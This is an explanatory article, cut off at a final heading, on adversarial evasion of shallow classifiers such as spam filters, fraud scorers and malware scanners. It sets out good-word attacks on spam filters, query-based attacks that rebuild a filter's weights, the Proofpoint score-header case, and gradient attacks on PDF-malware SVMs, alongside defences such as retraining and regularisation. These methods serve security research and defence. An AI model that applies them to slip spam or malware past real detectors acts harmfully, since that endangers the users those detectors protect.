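# Adversarial robustness of shallow classifiers in real-time analysis

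## Shallow classifiers, real-time limits and adversarial examples

Adversarial robustness is the degree to which a trained classifier keeps giving correct answers when someone deliberately alters its inputs. Most research on the subject since 2014 has dealt with deep neural networks that label images, but many of the classifiers that face attackers in daily use are far smaller. A mail server scores each message before delivery, a bank scores a card payment while the customer waits, and a network device scores traffic as it passes through. These are examples of real-time analysis, in which software classifies each input as it arrives, within a fixed limit on time and memory, and an automatic action follows. This software often uses shallow classifiers, which have few or no layers of learned intermediate features.

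### The model families

A classifier takes a list of numbers x = (x₁, …, xₙ), the features, and returns a class. For an email, the features might be word counts, and for a payment they might include the amount and the hours since the last purchase. With two classes, a common convention is that a positive score means harmful and a negative score means harmless.

The simplest rule is a linear score. The model multiplies each feature by a weight, then adds the products and a constant: f(x) = w·x + b = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b. The sign of the score gives the class. The points where the score is zero form a flat surface, the decision boundary. Logistic regression passes the same score through an S-shaped curve to get a probability, but the boundary stays flat.

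Naive Bayes measures how often each feature value occurs in each class. It treats the features as independent within each class, multiplies their frequencies together with the class's overall frequency, and returns the class with the larger product. Logarithms turn the product into a sum, so naive Bayes with word counts as features also computes a linear score. A word ten times as frequent in spam as in ordinary mail adds ln 10, about 2.3, to the score in favor of spam each time it appears.

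A linear support vector machine (SVM) also uses the rule w·x + b, but it is trained to find the boundary with the widest gap to the nearest training examples. A kernel SVM adds up weighted similarities between the input and a stored set of training examples, called support vectors, instead of weighted features. The boundary can curve if similarity falls off smoothly with distance, as in the popular RBF kernel. Each decision needs one comparison per support vector. Nearest-neighbour classifiers keep the entire training set, find the k stored examples closest to the input, and take a majority vote.

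A decision tree compares one feature at a time with a threshold (is the amount above 500?) until it reaches a leaf, which holds a class or a number. Single trees are crude, so engineers combine many of them. A random forest trains each tree on a random sample of the data and averages the outputs. Gradient boosting builds the trees in sequence, fits each one to the error left by the earlier ones, and adds the outputs. XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost are the well-known implementations. The score of any tree ensemble stays constant until a feature crosses a threshold, then jumps.

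Very small neural networks are a borderline case of shallow classifiers. They have one or two hidden layers with perhaps a few dozen units. Each unit computes a linear score and applies a simple non-linear function to it, and the next layer adds up the results.

### Why fast systems use them

A linear model with 100 features needs 100 multiplications and about as many additions to compute a score, and its weights fit in 400 bytes at 32-bit precision. An ensemble of 500 trees, each six levels deep, needs at most 3,000 comparisons. The work is small, and it has a known upper limit for a linear model or a tree of fixed depth. That limit matters more than the average when each result must meet a deadline.

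Shallow classifiers also suit the data. Payments, network connections and file headers are tabular, meaning that each record is a row and the columns have different meanings and units. Boosted trees have long performed well on such data. The newest alternatives are tabular foundation models, large pre-trained networks that take the labelled training table as input along with the new rows at prediction time. *Light-Weight Benchmarks Reveal the Hidden Hardware Cost of Zero-Shot Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) timed two of them against tuned trees. XGBoost processed full test batches in as little as 5 to 19 milliseconds and used no GPU memory. TabPFN was more than 2,000 times slower. TabICL was 11,000 times slower and used nearly 9 GB of GPU memory, with accuracy gains that rarely reached one percentage point.

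Newer versions have a real lead in quality. In *Beyond IID* (2026), TabICLv2 and TabPFN-2.6 improved on a tuned CatBoost by 2.5%, but they took much longer to predict, and CatBoost still offered the best trade between quality and prediction time. *TabBioMed* (2026), a benchmark of 94 biomedical tasks, found the same gap in prediction time and found that it widens as the table grows. So cost now does more than accuracy to keep trees in place. (All these timings come from general-purpose computers. They give no direct measure of a model on a chip with a deadline in microseconds, where the large networks would not fit at all.)

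Shallow models are also easier to audit. In a linear score, each feature contributes exactly wᵢxᵢ, so an analyst can list the contributions that blocked a payment. A single tree's decision can be traced as a path of comparisons, though an ensemble of hundreds of trees is much harder to read. An attacker who obtains the weights of a linear model can also use them to see which features to change.

### Attacks and attackers

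NIST (2025), the US standards institute, maintains a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, and its terms are the common ones. An evasion attack alters inputs to a model that is already trained and in use. A poisoning attack, by contrast, corrupts the training data or the model itself. The altered input in an evasion attack is an adversarial example: it resembles the original, but the model puts it in a different class. (NIST (2026) released a draft successor in November that concentrates on attacks on AI agents.)

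What "resembles" means depends on the domain. An altered photograph should look unchanged to a person. Visual similarity doesn't matter for network packets or malware, and an altered virus can differ from the original in thousands of bytes as long as it still runs and does harm. The features a model receives make up the feature space, while the email, file or payment they describe belongs to the problem space. An attacker works on the real object and can change only some of its features, which are called attacker-controllable. For example, a fraudster can choose the amount of a payment but cannot change the age of the stolen account. *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field by Biggio and Roli (2018), includes such limits in its definition of an attack. For instance, a malware author may be allowed to add instructions but not remove them.

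To measure an attack, researchers set a perturbation budget, ε, which is the largest change the attacker may make, and choose a norm to measure that change. The max norm (ℓ∞) measures the largest change to any single feature, the Euclidean norm (ℓ₂) measures the straight-line distance, the ℓ₁ norm adds up the absolute changes, and the ℓ₀ count is the number of features altered. All of these can be applied directly to pixels, which share one scale. For a table that mixes euros with hours, a norm means little until the columns are on comparable scales, and the choice of scale determines which attacks count as small.

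In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the system, including the weights. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and see the output, which may be a numerical score or just the final decision. NIST notes that recent black-box methods often succeed with fewer than 1,000 queries. Attackers can also collect similar data and train a copy of the system, called a surrogate model, on which they prepare the attack before trying it on the real system. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) found that attacks prepared on a surrogate reliably evaded the target SVM. Keeping the weights secret therefore offers less protection than one might expect. Biggio and Roli add that even black-box attackers always know something about the system. For example, anyone who attacks a malware detector knows roughly what it examines.

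White-box tests measure the worst case, but real attackers often use simpler methods. NIST describes a study in which researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had simply cropped, masked or blurred images, without using optimisation. This is somewhat reassuring about current attacks, but much less so about attackers with money at stake.

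The operating point is the score above which the system acts. Suppose a scanner checks a million files a day, of which 1,000 are malicious. A false-positive rate of 1% would produce 9,990 false alarms a day, about ten times the number of malicious files. *Learning to Evade Static PE Machine Learning Malware Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2018) notes that malware classifiers often have conservative thresholds for this reason. A higher threshold reduces false alarms, but it also means that an attacker doesn't have to lower a malicious file's score as much to evade detection.

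Certified robustness is a proof that no change within the perturbation budget alters the decision on a given input. A failed attack is weaker evidence, because a better attack may succeed. The proof takes one division for a linear model, but for some other models it requires heavy computation or is only statistical, as with randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes a vote.

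### The linear case in numbers

For example, a model might have three features with weights w = (2, −1, 0.5) and constant b = −1. For the input x = (1, 0.2, 0.4), the score is 2 − 0.2 + 0.2 − 1 = 1.0, so the model flags the input. An attacker looks for the smallest change to x that stops the model from flagging it.

Suppose the attacker can change each feature by at most ε. The attacker lowers every feature with a positive weight and raises every feature with a negative weight, each by ε. Each change lowers the score by ε times the absolute value of the weight, so together they lower it by ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + |w₃|) = 3.5ε. The score reaches zero when ε = 1.0/3.5 ≈ 0.286. In general, the smallest ε that brings the score to zero is |w·x + b| divided by the sum of the absolute weights.

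If the budget limits Euclidean distance, the shortest path to the boundary is in the direction of w, and the divisor becomes the Euclidean length of w. Here that length is √5.25 = 2.291, so the distance is 0.436. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard give both formulas in *DeepFool* (2015). *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (2018) adds the formula for the ℓ₁ norm, where the attacker puts the whole change into the feature with the largest weight.

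| Measure of the change | Divisor | Smallest change | Altered input, on the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest change to one feature (ℓ∞) | sum of absolute weights, 3.5 | 0.286 | (0.714, 0.486, 0.114) |
| Euclidean distance (ℓ₂) | length of w, 2.291 | 0.436 | (0.619, 0.390, 0.305) |
| Total of all changes (ℓ₁) | largest absolute weight, 2 | 0.500 | (0.5, 0.2, 0.4) |

These are instances of one rule, which *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) credits to Melachrinoudis (1997). The smallest change that can evade the model is the score divided by the dual norm of the weights, where the norms p and q are dual if 1/p + 1/q = 1. The formula provides both an attack and a certificate, because any change above 0.286 per feature in the right direction evades the model, and no change below 0.286 can.

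If the attacker cannot change the first feature, only the weights −1 and 0.5 count, and the required change per feature rises to 1.0/1.5 = 0.667. If the operator acts only on scores above 0.5, the margin halves, and with all three features free the distances fall to 0.143 and 0.218. The choice of features and the choice of threshold can therefore each matter as much as the training method.

Curved boundaries have no such formula. The DeepFool algorithm treats the model as linear around the current point, takes the step given by the Euclidean formula, and repeats until the class changes. This finds a small change but does not prove that it is the smallest. For nearest-neighbour classifiers, the exact smallest change can be computed. *Evaluating the Robustness of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers* (2019) splits the search into one optimisation problem for each stored example of another class and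 discards most of these problems early. Different search methods find the exact smallest change for trees.

### From ten features to 150,528

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used the linear case to explain why image classifiers fail so easily. If a linear classifier has n features and its weights have average size m, changing each feature by ε can move the score by εmn. The effect on the score therefore grows with n, even when ε stays the same.

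If the margin is 1.0 and the average weight is 1, an attacker with ten features must move each one by 0.1, a tenth of the range if features run from 0 to 1. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has three values per pixel, or 150,528 in all, so the required change per value is 1/150,528, or about 0.0000066. That is about 590 times smaller than one step of an ordinary 8-bit image, which is 1/255. An attacker restricted to whole steps could still reach the boundary by changing only 255 of the values by one step each.

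The effect of a change to the input depends as much on its direction as on its size. If every feature moves up or down by ε at random, most of the effects cancel, and the typical change in the score is ε√n. For the image, that is 388ε, compared with 150,528ε for the planned attack. With ten features, the planned attack changes the score only about three times as much as random noise does. A model with many features can therefore seem perfectly stable under random noise but have no resistance to an attacker. Random tests are less misleading for a model with few features, though they still overestimate its robustness.

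The comparison depends on its assumptions, since training on more features usually yields smaller weights and may widen the margin. But the effect also appears in real linear models. Goodfellow and colleagues trained logistic regression to distinguish handwritten 3s from 7s in images with pixel values between 0 and 1. The model misclassified 1.6% of the original images, and 99% after they shifted each pixel by 0.25 in whichever direction increased the model's loss.

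It is less clear whether the same account explains deep networks. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) measured how often a network switches between linear pieces along a line through an input. Adversarial directions crossed more pieces than random ones, the reverse of what the linear explanation assumes. Theorists are still working on the question, as in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026). The explanation is settled for linear classifiers because the formula is exact.

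### The image-research toolkit, 2013 to 2018

The first adversarial attacks targeted linear filters. Biggio and Roli trace the field to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, followed shortly by Lowd and Meek, showed that a few well-chosen changes to the words of a spam email could defeat a linear filter. They object to the common practice of dating the field from 2014. Dalvi and colleagues also proposed a defence: retraining the filter repeatedly on simulated attacks.

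Non-linear models, which researchers had hoped for some years would be safer, also proved vulnerable to evasion. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017), first presented in 2013, described an attack on kernel SVMs and neural networks that follows the gradient, the direction in input space in which the score changes fastest. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) reported that hardly perceptible changes made deep image networks misclassify, and that the same change often made a second network, trained on different data, misclassify too. That study grew out of an interest in what such networks learn rather than a concern with security. *Adequacy of the Gradient-Descent Method for Classifier Evasion Attacks* (Han and Rubinstein, 2017) cited successful evasion of deep networks, SVMs, logistic regression,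 decision trees and nearest neighbours.

The image results drew a great many researchers in, and they produced a small set of standard tools. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, is a single step. With L(θ, x, y) for the loss, the penalty for misclassifying input x with true class y under model parameters θ, the attacker computes

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)).

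The attack moves every feature by exactly ε, up or down according to the sign of the gradient. On a linear model, this is the worst-case attack from the table. With ε = 0.3, it changes the worked example's input to (0.7, 0.5, 0.1) and lowers the score from 1.0 to −0.05.

On a curved surface one long step can miss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many short ones,

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y))),

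where α is the step size and Π moves the point back inside the budget whenever a step has carried it out. For the max norm, Π just clips each feature to within ε of its original value. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, restarted PGD from up to 100,000 random points around an image and kept arriving at nearly the same loss. They took this as evidence that no other attack that relies on gradients would do much better.

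The same paper put attack and defence into a single formula. The aim is to find parameters that solve

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where S is the set of changes that the attacker may make. The inner maximum is the attack. The outer minimum is ordinary training, except that it runs on the attacked inputs, and this is adversarial training. In practice PGD supplies an approximate inner maximum at every training step. Mądry and colleagues' network for handwritten digits kept an accuracy above 89% under their strongest attacks, and the one for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, kept 46%. They also found that robust networks need considerably more capacity than networks that only have to classify clean inputs, which is awkward news for a model whose size the clock dictates.

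For linear models, the inner maximum can be computed without a search. The worst attack lowers a harmful example's score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, so the trainer subtracts that amount and proceeds as usual. With ε = 0.1, the example above would count as 0.65 instead of 1.0. Biggio and Roli cite a matching result for linear SVMs by Xu and colleagues, who showed that training against bounded worst-case noise is equivalent to training with a penalty on the weights, measured in the dual norm. If the attacker changes a few features a lot, the penalty is on the largest weight, which spreads the weights evenly; if the attacker changes every feature slightly, it is on the sum of the absolute weights. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that a linear score cannot stay flat around each training example and still differ between examples, so robust training can pick a better slope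 but cannot eliminate it.

Many defences of the period worked by making the gradient useless to attacks such as FGSM and PGD, for instance by rounding the input or adding random transformations. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference that year and found that seven relied on this effect. They broke six of the seven completely and one partially, mostly by substituting a smooth approximation for the part that blocked the gradient or by averaging over the randomness. Adversarial training in the style of Mądry and colleagues withstood their attacks, with 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The paper lists symptoms of a hidden gradient, including a black-box attack that beats a white-box one and an attack that fails even when the perturbation is unlimited in size.

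A tree ensemble's score is constant between thresholds, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere, and PGD applied directly to a random forest makes no progress. An evaluation that used only PGD would make the model appear robust, but an attacker could still train a smooth surrogate and transfer the attack, or search the thresholds directly.

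## Spam filters and the addition of innocent words

In a linear spam filter, each word moves the score by a fixed amount whatever else the message contains, so an attack needs no gradient search. Spammers were exploiting this by 2004. They kept the sales pitch unchanged and added words common in ordinary mail, a technique known as the good-word attack.

### How the words add up

A naive Bayes filter adds up the weights of the words it finds, plus a constant for how common spam is overall, and compares the sum with a threshold. Logistic regression, which text researchers often call maximum entropy or maxent, computes the same kind of sum. Naive Bayes sets each word's weight separately from that word's counts, while maxent training adjusts all the weights together until the predictions fit the labelled messages.

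Suppose a message scores 4.2 against a threshold of 0, and the spammer has a list of innocent words that each lower the score by 0.8. Five of them bring the score down to 0.2, and the filter still blocks the message. A sixth brings it to −0.6, and the message gets through. The linear distance formula gives 4.2/0.8 = 5.25, which rounds up to six because the spammer can only add whole words. If each word lowered the score by 1.5, three would be enough.

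### Filtering as a game

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) models spam filtering as a game between the filter's operator and the spammer. The operator gains from correct decisions, loses from mistakes, and may incur a cost for measuring a feature, though this cost is almost zero for email. The spammer gains a fixed amount for each spam message that gets through and incurs a cost for each change, since a message altered too heavily no longer sells anything.

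The threshold depends on the values the operator assigns to correct and incorrect decisions. Dalvi and colleagues gave each correct decision a value of 1 and each missed spam message a value of −1. For a blocked legitimate message they tried −10, −100 and −1,000. At −10, blocking a message is the better choice only if the odds that it is spam exceed (1 + 10)/(1 + 1) = 5.5. The odds must exceed 50.5 at −100 and 500.5 at −1,000. On the logarithmic scale of the score, these thresholds are 1.7, 3.9 and 6.2. If each added word lowers the score by 0.8, the spammer therefore needs nearly three fewer words for each tenfold increase in the penalty for blocking a legitimate message.

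The spammer moves first, looking for the cheapest set of changes that lowers the message's score to the threshold, and makes them only if they cost less than the message will earn. If every added word costs the same, the spammer adds the most innocent words first. If the costs differ, finding the cheapest set is a version of the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard. Rounding the scores to a grid makes the problem manageable, and the spammer can reach any desired precision by using a finer grid.

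Naive Bayes uses unaltered training mail to estimate how likely a spam message is to have a given content. Once spammers adapt, however, spam that is easy to disguise no longer arrives in its original form. To account for this, the new filter adds up, for each incoming message, the probabilities of all the original spam messages that the spammer's best strategy would have turned into it. There are far too many possible originals to list, but the best strategy makes no unnecessary changes, so undoing any one change must put the message back over the spam threshold. In the example, removing one of the six words raises the score from −0.6 to 0.2. Checking for this property rules out most candidates, and the new filter took less than 5 milliseconds per email on average.

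One test used 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages from a linguistics mailing list. The spammer could add up to 20 words to each message. At the lowest false-alarm penalty, plain naive Bayes missed 94 spam messages before the attack and all 481 after it. The adversary-aware filter missed 93 and blocked no legitimate mail, while plain naive Bayes had blocked two legitimate messages. When the spammer replaced words with synonyms instead of adding words, the adversary-aware filter missed 164 spam messages and naive Bayes missed 408.

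These results assume that the spammer knows the original filter exactly, that the filter's operator knows the spammer's exact strategy, and that the spammer doesn't know the filter has changed. In the example, adding a seventh word as a precaution would be enough to break the pattern, because removing one word from a message at −1.4 leaves it at −0.6, still below the threshold.

Dalvi and colleagues also let the spammer and the filter adapt to each other over many rounds. When the spammer could only add words, the filter's average utility kept alternating between two values. Words that the spammer used in one round appeared in so much spam that the next filter no longer treated them as innocent. The spammer then dropped them, and a round later the filter treated them as innocent again. Each new filter learned only from the latest round's mail, so keeping older attacks in the training data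 might dampen the cycle.

### Learning a filter from its yes/no answers

In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) dropped the assumption that the spammer knows the filter. Their attacker has one blocked message and one accepted message, knows which features might matter, and can send test messages to an account behind the filter to see which ones arrive. The attacker needs only a small change that gets a particular message through, not a full copy of the filter. Lowd and Meek studied how the number of test messages grows with the number of features, n.

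For numerical features, the attack starts from the blocked message and changes one feature at a time to its value in the accepted message. With n features, the classifier's decision flips within n queries, and the feature changed last must have a non-zero weight. A binary search on that feature then finds a point right next to the decision boundary. From there, the attacker moves each of the other features until the decision flips, and uses the distance moved to calculate that feature's weight relative to the first. Halving the error takes about one more query per feature, so the total number of queries stays polynomial. The attacker then changes the single feature with the highest ratio of weight to cost.

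Words are harder because each one is either present or absent and can't be adjusted gradually. Lowd and Meek proved that even deciding whether a given word can ever change the filter's answer is NP-complete. Their approximation algorithm starts with a message the filter accepts, treats its differences from the spam as changes, and undoes them one at a time as long as the filter still accepts the result. It also tries to replace any two remaining changes with a single new one. When neither step works any more, the message has at most twice as many changes as the smallest possible disguise, provided that all changes count equally. If a disguise with fewer than half as many changes existed, its best change would do more to get the message through than the two weakest changes in the current message combined, and the algorithm would have found that swap.

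An attack can require a lot of email even when the number of queries grows only polynomially. With 100 alterations and a dictionary of 23,000 words, one pass has 4,950 pairs of alterations to consider and more than 110 million possible swaps. Lowd and Meek reduced this by remembering failed changes and testing far fewer pairs. Against filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages, the median attack took 261,000 queries for naive Bayes and 119,000 for maxent. Limiting the attacker to the 1,000 most common English words reduced these figures to 25,000 and 10,000. More than half of the disguises used at most 17% more word changes than the minimum, and the worst used 50% more. The medians exclude the 16% of naive Bayes runs and 28% of maxent runs that could not start because no exchange of words in the message body changed the filter's classification.

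### A word list for every message

A bulk spammer has more use for one word list that works on most messages than for the smallest change that disguises a single message. Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, measured how long such a list must be. They used the same Hotmail data and set both filters to block 10% of legitimate mail, a high figure that partly reflected mistakes in the users' labels. A stricter limit of 5% made the filters easier to attack. They scaled the weights so that the median blocked spam message scored 1 above the threshold. Adding words whose weights total −1 therefore gets half of the blocked spam through.

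Adding random dictionary words made a message look more like spam, because spam already contained so many of them. Adding the most common English words worked, but it took between 845 and 2,110 of them. A better method, which needed only public data, was to add words that were frequent in news articles or online discussions and rare in an archive of spam.

An attacker who can send test messages can do even better. In the simpler method, the attacker takes a message that the filter only just blocks, adds dictionary words one at a time, and keeps each word that gets the message through. In the second method, the attacker also collects spam-like words and adds one of them together with an innocent word. The filter's decision shows which of the two has the larger weight. The table gives the number of words needed to get half of the blocked spam through, with the number of queries in brackets.

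| Attack | Naive Bayes | Maxent |
|---|---|---|
| Words frequent in ordinary text and rare in spam | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| First good words found | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Best good words | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

Maxent was more accurate than naive Bayes on unaltered mail, missing 31% less spam. But it was much easier to evade once the attacker could send queries, because it relied on a few very strong words. Adding its most innocent word alone moved the median blocked message 63% of the way to the threshold, compared with 13% for naive Bayes.

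How many queries are worth sending depends on the target. Lowd and Meek judged it reasonable to send 100,000 test messages to get 10 million emails through, while even 10,000 might be too many if the filter protects only 1,000 accounts.

They also considered two defences that would probably fail. A filter could search for lists of unrelated words, but a spammer can copy paragraphs that contain many innocent words or generate them with a language model, which was an advanced idea in 2005 and is trivial now. A filter could also give random wrong answers to confuse the attacker, but the attacker can repeat each query and average the results, and the operator is left with a less accurate filter.

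### Retraining on altered mail

Frequent retraining was the only defence that Lowd and Meek found effective. They divided their 10,000 test messages into two halves. In the first half, they added good words to each spam message until it got through, giving up after 100 words. They retrained the filters with these messages, giving the messages extra weight, and tested the filters on the second half. Before retraining, the attack with the best words had reduced the amount of blocked spam by 87% for naive Bayes and by 99.9% for maxent. Afterwards, the amount of altered spam that each filter blocked was within 1.4% of the amount of unaltered spam it had originally blocked.

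This is a good result against a known attack, since the altered messages in both halves drew on the same word lists. It is weaker evidence about a spammer who makes a new list, which took only a few thousand queries against the original filters. Lowd and Meek wrote that they "assume (and hope!)" that operators can retrain faster than spammers can find new words. Retraining on spam padded with ordinary words also makes the filter associate those words with spam, so it may misclassify legitimate mail that contains them. An attacker who sends such spam to cause these errors is poisoning the training data.

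Retraining is still standard practice. According to the model card of Proofpoint (2026), an email-security company, analysts confirm false alarms and missed threats, and these corrections feed into the next round of training. A new model first runs beside the current one on live mail without affecting delivery, and replaces it only if it performs better. The card lists tests of precision and recall on labelled messages, but no test on deliberately altered mail.

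### Spreading the weight

Retraining reacts to words that spammers have already used. A more general approach is to avoid giving any word a very large weight. If each added word takes the spammer the same effort, the largest weights determine how much effort an attack takes. To get a message with a score of 4.2 past the filter, a spammer needs only two words weighted −2.5 each, compared with six weighted −0.8.

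Lowd and Meek trained a maxent filter with a stronger penalty on large weights. Each good-word attack then needed 60% to 100% more words, though the filter remained easier to attack than naive Bayes. They expected an even stronger penalty to make the filter more robust but less accurate on ordinary mail. Pruning a model down to a few strong features to save time or memory makes it easier to evade.

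*Nightmare at Test Time* (Globerson and Roweis, 2006) built the attack into the training of a linear SVM. SVMs are usually trained with the hinge loss, which is zero for an example on the correct side of the boundary with a score of at least 1, and grows in proportion to any shortfall. For each training example, the paper's method deletes the K features that most help the correct answer, then computes the loss on the remaining features.

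For example, a seven-word spam message might score 4.2 under two different filters. The first filter gives two of the words 2.0 and 1.5, and the other five 0.7 together. The second gives each word 0.6. Ordinary training favours neither filter, because both have zero loss. With K = 2, deleting the two highest-scoring words leaves the first filter with a score of 0.7 and a loss of 0.3, while the second still scores 3.0 and has no loss. Training against the worst deletion therefore favours even weights. The trained filter still computes the same sum, so the defence adds no time per message.

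However, training requires much more computation. The number of variables in the optimisation problem is roughly the number of training messages times the number of features. Globerson and Roweis considered training feasible with about 1,000 of each. The Hotmail filters, with 500,000 messages and 290,000 features, would need about 145 billion variables.

The spam experiments used only 50 training messages and 300 test messages at a time. On a public collection with 57 terms, the method made fewer errors than an ordinary SVM, even with no features deleted. On a private collection with 185 terms, it did better than the SVM with up to 20 features deleted. Beyond that, both methods did no better than always guessing the more common class.

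Deletion is a natural model of a spammer who writes "vi@gra" so that the filter no longer recognises the word, but a less direct model of one who adds innocent words. However, the method also deletes the most innocent words from legitimate training messages, which discourages the filter from relying on only a few of them. This should make good-word attacks harder too, although Globerson and Roweis tested only random deletions.

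### When regularisation amounts to robustness

Regularisation, a penalty on the size of the weights, is usually used to prevent overfitting and was common long before spam became a concern. *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines* (Xu, Caramanis and Mannor, 2008) gives conditions under which training an SVM with this penalty is equivalent to training it against worst-case noise.

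Let an adversary move each of the m training examples xᵢ by some δᵢ, with a limit c on the total movement: ‖δ₁‖ + … + ‖δₘ‖ ≤ c. Training against the worst such movement means solving

min over w, b of [ max over δ₁, …, δₘ of Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢ(w·(xᵢ − δᵢ) + b)) ],

where yᵢ is +1 or −1 according to the class. The theorem states that this is equivalent to the regularised problem

min over w, b of [ c‖w‖* + Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b)) ],

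where ‖w‖* is the dual norm of the weights.

If no flat boundary separates the two classes perfectly, then for any w and b at least one example lies on the wrong side, where its loss grows in proportion to any further push. An adversary who uses the whole budget on that example raises the total loss by c‖w‖*. Dividing the budget among several examples cannot raise it further, because no example's loss grows faster than ‖w‖* per unit of movement. The worst-case loss is therefore the ordinary loss plus c‖w‖*.

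If a flat boundary separates the training data, as is usual when there are more features than messages, the penalised loss is only an upper bound on the worst-case loss. For the two to be equal, the set of allowed movements must also be symmetric, so that every movement has an equally damaging one in the opposite direction. This condition fails when a spammer can add words but not remove them.

The theorem differs most from the spam problem in its shared budget. The limit c applies to the whole training set, while a spammer can alter every message. If each of m messages could move by c, the total would be mc, or 500,000 times c for a training set the size of Lowd and Meek's. Xu and colleagues consider a per-example budget too pessimistic for ordinary noise, and they use the shared budget to explain why regularised SVMs do well on new data. The per-example budget describes a determined spammer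 more accurately, and under it the trainer has to subtract the attacker's effect from every example's margin.

The result extends to kernel SVMs, but the adversary in that case moves points in the kernel's implicit feature space instead of changing the input directly. For the RBF kernel, the training data are always separable in that space, so again only the upper bound holds. Gradient attacks on kernel models came later, in work on malware.

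### Scores in email headers: the Proofpoint case

Lowd and Meek's attacker learned one bit from each test message. Proofpoint's commercial email filter revealed much more, because it wrote numerical spam scores into the headers of the messages it processed. The security researchers Pearce and Landers (2019) found this and, in *Proofpoint Functional Extraction*, released code that used the scores to train a copy of the scoring model. NIST's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020), the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, confirms that an attacker could use such a copy to write emails that receive better scores.

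PromptRiskDB's *ProofPoint Evasion* reproduces the steps of an attack listed in MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Researchers collected emails with the scores ProofPoint's filter had given them and chose one score, "mlxlogscore", that correlated with the others. It generally ran from 1 to 999, and higher meant safer. They trained a neural network to predict this score from the words in each email, ignoring word order, then searched this surrogate offline for influential words. "Calculation", "asset" and "tyson" were among the words that raised the score, and "software", "99" and "unsub" were among those that lowered it. The researchers used these findings to write malicious emails that got past the real filter.

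Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) rated the severity as low, at 3.7. According to the company, the copied score was an interim value that the product did not use directly to block spam, and the company updated its spam rules every five minutes. Most customers also ran a second engine that adapted in real time and separately for each recipient. These are reasonable points, and they limit how useful a copy made one day would be the next. Neither the company nor NIST reports what share of altered emails got through.

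The response also shows how the scores could reach outsiders. If a customer's system accepted mail for an address that didn't exist, a later server could return the message to its sender with the score header attached. Proofpoint recommended that customers check recipients before accepting mail. It said they could also remove the header without making the product less effective.

A numerical score helps an attacker much more than a yes or no. If a linear filter's scores are visible, an attacker can compare two messages that differ by one word and learn that word's exact weight, without first finding the decision boundary. Scores on unrelated messages can also serve as training data for a surrogate. Even an interim score helps if it correlates with the final decision. Hiding the scores removes this shortcut but doesn't prevent the attack, since Lowd and Meek needed only yes/no answers to find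 lists of 9 and 29 words. Administrators use scores to investigate why a filter blocked a message, but they can keep them in internal logs and strip them from any mail that goes back to a sender.

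## Malware scanners and gradient attacks on support vector machines

Malware authors can use a counterpart of the good-word attack on spam filters, because a malicious file usually still works after they add harmless content to it. But they have to avoid changes that break the file, and if the detector's boundary is curved, the most useful addition differs from file to file.

A scanner checks a file when it arrives or when the user opens it. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* describes a common arrangement in which signatures, which match known attacks, quickly filter out most of them and a learned model examines the rest. Microsoft's Defender antivirus sends a list of an unfamiliar file's features from the user's computer to a cloud service, which classifies the file in real time. Many scanners use static features, which software can read without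 running the file.

In 2013, Biggio and colleagues attacked detectors of malicious PDFs. A PDF is a hierarchy of objects such as pages, images and scripts, and keywords give each object's type. The detectors count how often each keyword occurs and ignore what the objects contain. About 100 different keywords appeared in the training files, so each file became a list of about 100 counts. Removing an object can break the file, but adding one is easy, so the attack is only allowed to raise counts. Researchers call an attacker with this restriction add-only.

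### Descending the score

With g(x) for the detector's score, positive for malicious files, and x⁰ for the counts of the original file, the attacker solves

minimise g(x), subject to d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max and x ≥ x⁰,

where d is the total number of added keywords. The attacker doesn't stop at the decision boundary, because the operator could catch a file just beyond it by moving the threshold slightly.

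Against a linear SVM, this amounts to a good-word attack, except that each keyword's count has a cap, which Biggio and colleagues set at 100. For an SVM with the RBF kernel k(x, xᵢ) = exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²), the direction of steepest descent is

−∇g(x) = 2γ Σ αᵢ yᵢ k(x, xᵢ)(x − xᵢ),

where αᵢ is the weight of support vector xᵢ and yᵢ is +1 for a malicious file and −1 for a benign one. Each malicious support vector pushes the file away and each benign one pulls it closer, and nearby support vectors usually matter most. Since counts are whole numbers, the attack makes the allowed change that best matches this direction, then computes the gradient again.

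This can lead into regions where the training data contained no files at all. The score there is partly an accident of training, and the descent may stop at a low point that is still on the malicious side. Biggio and colleagues therefore added a term that rewards closeness to known benign files:

F(x) = g(x) − (λ/n) Σ exp(−d(x, xᵢ)/h),

where the sum runs over n benign files. They set h to 10, so a benign file 10 keywords away contributes 0.37 to the sum and one 50 keywords away contributes 0.007. The parameter λ sets the strength of the pull. The attack then takes a less direct path and may need more additions, but it is less likely to get stuck.

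### What the attack achieved

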